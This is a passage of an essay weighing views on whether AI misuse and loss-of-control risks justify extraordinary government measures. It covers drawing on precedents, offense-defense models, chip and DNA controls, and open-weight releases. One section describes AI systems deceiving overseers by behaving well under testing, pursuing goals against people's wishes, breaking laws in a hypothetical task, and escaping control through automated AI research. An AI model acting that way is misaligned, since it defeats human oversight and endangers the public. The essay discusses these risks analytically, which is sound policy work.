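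The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that slow adoption explains why AI has not transformed employment but offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. Its optimism about containing misuse depends on defenders being able to keep up with attackers. It predicts a rough transition in which schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

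Toner also expects dangerous capabilities to spread, but is less confident that societies will be ready. The adaptation buffer may be too short, or power companies may be too hard to reform. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. If several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She limits her argument to misuse. People have long experience of criminals using new tools, but none of machines more capable than themselves, so she doubts that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

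In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders. They would keep it from terrorists and rogue states if it favours attackers and a single attack could be catastrophic. In their view, AI that can help someone design a disease or attack a power grid meets both conditions. They want governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard model weights against theft, and AI services to screen out malicious users. For example, a chip could check its location and shut down if someone had smuggled it abroad.

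In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that people could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not keep the secret for long, governments could not remove all the glass, and among billions of people some would want to destroy a city.

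Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

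Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, ordinary adaptation will not be enough for some inventions, and protection would sometimes have to exist before the invention does. He thinks general protection against easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere.

### Speed

Malware is the closest precedent for the speed of AI. The Slammer worm finished spreading before anyone could respond, so only preparation helped. But Slammer was a fixed program that used one known flaw. With AI, attackers' abilities can also improve every few months, so defences that are adequate now may fail within half a year.

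Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Driverless cars needed more than two decades of development because companies could not safely test them on public roads at full scale. A hospital program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had spotted the sepsis first.

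The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes these speed limits and expects developments within two to ten years that cause a profound jump in capabilities. A forum essay, *AI is not normal technology*, objects more fundamentally that gradual effects would not show AI to be continuous with earlier technologies. Change can be gradual and still exceed what any existing safeguard was designed to handle.

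The economic evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor. In spring 2026 American unemployment was below 5 per cent and growth was about average. But forecasts of AI's abilities have moved against their view, towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares two large surveys of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023 the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier but was still 2116.

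These dates are weak evidence about timing. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the surveys predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. Sarma and colleagues also found that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Some heads of leading AI companies expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. If they are right, such AI may arrive before governments finish much of the preparation they are now considering.

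Slow adoption by employers is compatible with fast-moving crime, however, so the economic figures are weak evidence about misuse.

### Copying without materials

Cryptography is the closest earlier case to a technology that people can copy for free. Once researchers had published it, no government could withdraw it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the failed American restrictions of the 1990s as a warning against trying similar restrictions on AI. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and its spread made online banking and shopping possible. Failing to contain a tool for attacking power grids would be much worse for a society, unless the same tool also protects the grids.

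Many people have instead compared AI to nuclear technology, which governments managed to contain. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and a few countries can control who gets them, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. AI also has far more peaceful uses, so controls would burden many more people.

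Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can restrict advanced chips as they have restricted uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of these chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn answer that smugglers have already taken large numbers of chips to China, that Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. They think export controls delay the spread of advanced AI but cannot stop it altogether.

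The history of precursor controls supports this middle view. Closing two chemical suppliers in 1995 made methamphetamine scarce for months, until producers found other sources. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They say a government determined to prevent that spread for longer would then have to ban open-weight models and license new releases.

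Horowitz and Kahn's third point, about strategic value, is less convincing for misuse. They argue that even an old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model is less useful than a new one. That may be true for armies and economies, but if a model is good enough to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it stays good enough after better ones appear.

### Many harmful uses at once

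Of the earlier cases, drones come closest to being a single technology with many harmful uses. The same consumer model could smuggle phones into a prison, drop a grenade or close an airport, and each problem needed its own response. But all drones fly, so a net or a radio receiver can help in several settings. AI can help someone forge a voice, break into a computer or design a virus, but these harms have nothing else in common that a defender could detect.

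The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay replies, thinks AI justifies extraordinary controls because models develop abilities that even their makers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that if nobody can predict the next misuse, it makes sense to protect the likely targets. Most of these already face similar attacks from people without AI, so better hospital security, for example, helps whether or not the attackers use AI.

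This reply works well for threats that arrive one at a time. It is a weaker answer to Toner's worry about several arriving at once, because the same officials and engineers would have to handle all of them on the same budgets. The ransomware and patching problems of 2026, which came from computer security alone, already stretched hospitals and volunteer programmers.

An attacker still needs physical materials to make a biological weapon, and views on controlling those materials largely converge. Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner, and Bostrom all support some form of control over synthetic DNA, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the screening of DNA orders as a model for AI services. People can therefore support the American purchasing rules of November 2026 without first agreeing on what kind of technology AI is.

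### The size of the worst event

The attacks in the historical record, even the Oklahoma City bombing and NotPetya, were small enough for societies to learn from. A simple model shows why size matters so much:

harm before adaptation = events per year × harm per event × years until the response works

The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| | Attacks on hospital computers | Engineered disease |
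|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 200 | 0.0004 (one in 2,500 years) |
| Deaths per event | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Years until the response works | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths before then | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of no event in that time | Practically none | 99.8% |

The expected number of deaths is the same, but only the hospital attacks happen often enough to learn from. If AI made both kinds of event ten times as common, hospitals would suffer about 38 attacks a week instead of 4, and officials would notice within days. The disease would still have a 98 per cent chance of not appearing in the next five years, so a government that waited for evidence of the increased danger would probably see none.

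Now suppose that nobody responds until the first event has happened. The total is then the harm from the first event plus the expected harm during the five years that follow:

- Hospitals: 2 + 2,000 = 2,002 deaths
- Disease: 1,000,000 + 2,000 = 1,002,000 deaths

Responding twice as fast would save 1,000 lives in either case. That is half of the hospital deaths but only 0.1 per cent of the disease deaths, because nearly all of the disease deaths come from the event that people learned from.

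Learning from accidents is acceptable when each one is small, when they are frequent enough to show whether a measure works, and when society can recover from them. Most fraud and computer crime fits this description. Car crashes did too, but about four million American deaths show how much harm can still occur when the response takes decades. For a possible mass-casualty event, societies have to rely on forecasts, exercises and tests, such as sending trial orders to DNA suppliers.

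The model treats events as independent and their frequency as constant, but one attack may inspire others, and AI may keep improving during the five years. It also leaves out the possibility that a partial response may help long before a complete one is ready.

Bostrom describes a similar trade-off between how easy an attack is and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but civilisation would probably not last long if the same five could use that year to make a disease that kills billions. His threshold of 1.2 billion deaths could come from 1,200 attacks that each kill a million people or from a single attack.

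Researchers disagree about how close AI brings anyone to making such a disease. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2025 that some AI systems already scored better than experts on several virology tests. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that knowledge is only one obstacle, and that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and skills learned through practice. A good test score is weak evidence that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. But the record of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that some groups would try, so the other obstacles must be enough to stop them. Aum tried to obtain biological weapons, and despite its limited expertise it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

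### Whether the harm can be undone

Societies usually recover from accidents and attacks, even though the deaths they cause are permanent. Crews clear the road after a crash, and networks were running normally again within days of the Slammer worm. The closest precedent for lasting damage is stolen data, because a medical record can't be made private again once criminals have it.

Computer worms are also the best match for harm that multiplies by itself after release, as a disease does. They are a poor guide to recovery, because an owner can wipe an infected computer and restore it from a backup, which nobody can do for a patient. Software attacks can also cause physical damage that is slow to repair. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers could switch large numbers of thermostats on and off together until power surges burned out the grid's transformers, which can take years to replace.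 Spare transformers would serve the same purpose as backups, but someone would have to pay for them before the attack.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of unusual input to see whether it breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that many essential systems go unpatched for years. A water company may be unable to shut down its equipment for an update, or the firm that wrote the software may have closed.

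*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) helps explain how both can be right. It examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For example, a half-built border wall is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, but a complete wall can keep the enemy out. More spending on both sides may therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

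They apply this to software with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, with neither number larger than *N*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is:

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker's gain peaks when each side finds five, and disappears when each finds all ten. The formula assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. The last column below changes that, as an illustration, and assumes that they fix only half:

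| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

If half the fixes are never installed, the attacker's gain keeps rising as AI improves and never reaches a turning point. A well-run browser company is probably close to the middle column, and a small hospital is probably closer to the last one.

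The slow patching of volunteer projects in 2026 is consistent with this. Proofs that software cannot crash could help by reducing the number of flaws to begin with. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders do better when they and attackers tend to discover the same flaws, as seems likely if both use similar AI models. But the simple version of their model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, and programmers release new code every day.

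Some kinds of conflict have no turning point. In one analysis of missile attacks on a ship, each defensive missile has some chance of missing. If one in five misses, two attacking missiles get through when each side fires ten, and twenty get through when each side fires a hundred. Swarms of drones may be different, because defending drones can wait in the air and take on several attackers in turn.

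Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with diseases to later research. A defender who develops a separate vaccine for each possible virus will leave an enormous number of viruses uncovered, and the attacker can choose any of them. Good masks and clean indoor air work against most airborne diseases, including ones nobody has seen. That is a strong reason to favour the general measures on Toner's list, such as protective equipment and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, over preparations for particular viruses.

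### Systems that act for themselves

No earlier case is a close match for an AI system that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. Cars and dynamite did nothing unless somebody used them. The Morris worm is the nearest case, since its author lost control of it, but it could not plan, learn from failure or have intentions to hide. Its code never changed, and programmers stopped it by studying that code.

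Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary caution will catch dangerous systems early, because organisations give a new system more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

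The difficulty is that a system may behave well because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and better AI also helps them detect deception. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more worried about AI that does AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and people might have just one chance to keep control.

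They also describe a slower route, in which companies hand over one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors do, until nobody can switch the systems off without wrecking the economy. Cars are a fair precedent for that dependence, since many Americans came to rely on them, but cars never took over the decisions about where to build roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Such a risk isn't necessarily small. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. But the astronomers knew which measurements they needed and had years to make them.

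Two recent works suggest what to watch for. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes tests such as whether AI systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether harm grows faster than oversight. Sarma and colleagues would revise any plan that assumes slow progress if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it had largely automated more than half of AI research. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of AI research is automated, but they have commercial reasons not to publish the result.

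### False alarms and faster adaptation

Predictions of technological disaster have often been wrong. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, a 2025 opinion piece from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes earlier fears about automation, privacy and dependence on machines. It argues that rules and gradual improvements kept these problems manageable and will do the same for the problems AI causes. Makrehchi likewise finds no past technology that made society ungovernable.

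Past failed predictions of disaster are a good reason to distrust any particular new one, but a record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each of six major technologies had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the society that adopted it. The chance of surviving all six would be 53 per cent (0.9⁶), and only societies that survived could look back on the record. Some warnings also look false because people acted on them and prevented the harm.

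Experts have been too confident in the other direction as well. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1954 American scientists expected one of their hydrogen bombs to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands.

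AI may also speed up adaptation, which is a stronger reason for optimism. It already finds flaws in software, writes fixes and proves that programs have certain properties, and it could help design vaccines. But it speeds up only some of the work. If a response takes ten years, including two of research, making the research ten times faster still leaves 8.2 years. In 2020 companies designed Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials and manufacturing meant that the first large Western vaccination programme began only in December, by which time the disease had killed about 1.5 million people.

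Attackers also face bottlenecks that AI does not remove. Someone who wants to spread a disease still has to obtain materials and make the pathogen work. A computer attack involves far fewer such steps, so AI's help with adaptation should matter most in software, provided that organisations can install fixes almost as fast as AI can write them.

### When the policies conflict

Many of the four positions' recommendations are compatible. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to use AI. The positions conflict over open-weight models. Releasing them strengthens defenders and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies if AI is a normal technology, but it removes one of the few ways to stop AI if AI could escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor say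 compromise is unlikely to resolve this, and recommend promoting open models cautiously while preparing to change course.

Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, but a company can release a delayed one later, which favours some delay for the most capable models. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Governments in Germany and Italy used laws meant for anarchist bombers against peaceful socialists, and the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers would give a bad government far more power than those laws did. A short delay with a fixed end date carries less risk of a mistake that is hard to reverse than either immediate release or permanent control.

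Such a delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. In slides that share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the 2025 essay, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". The 2026 essay, however, calls the American government's record on resilience underwhelming and blames decades of accumulated procedure and vetoes, which would also slow the response to a threat that left only months to prepare.
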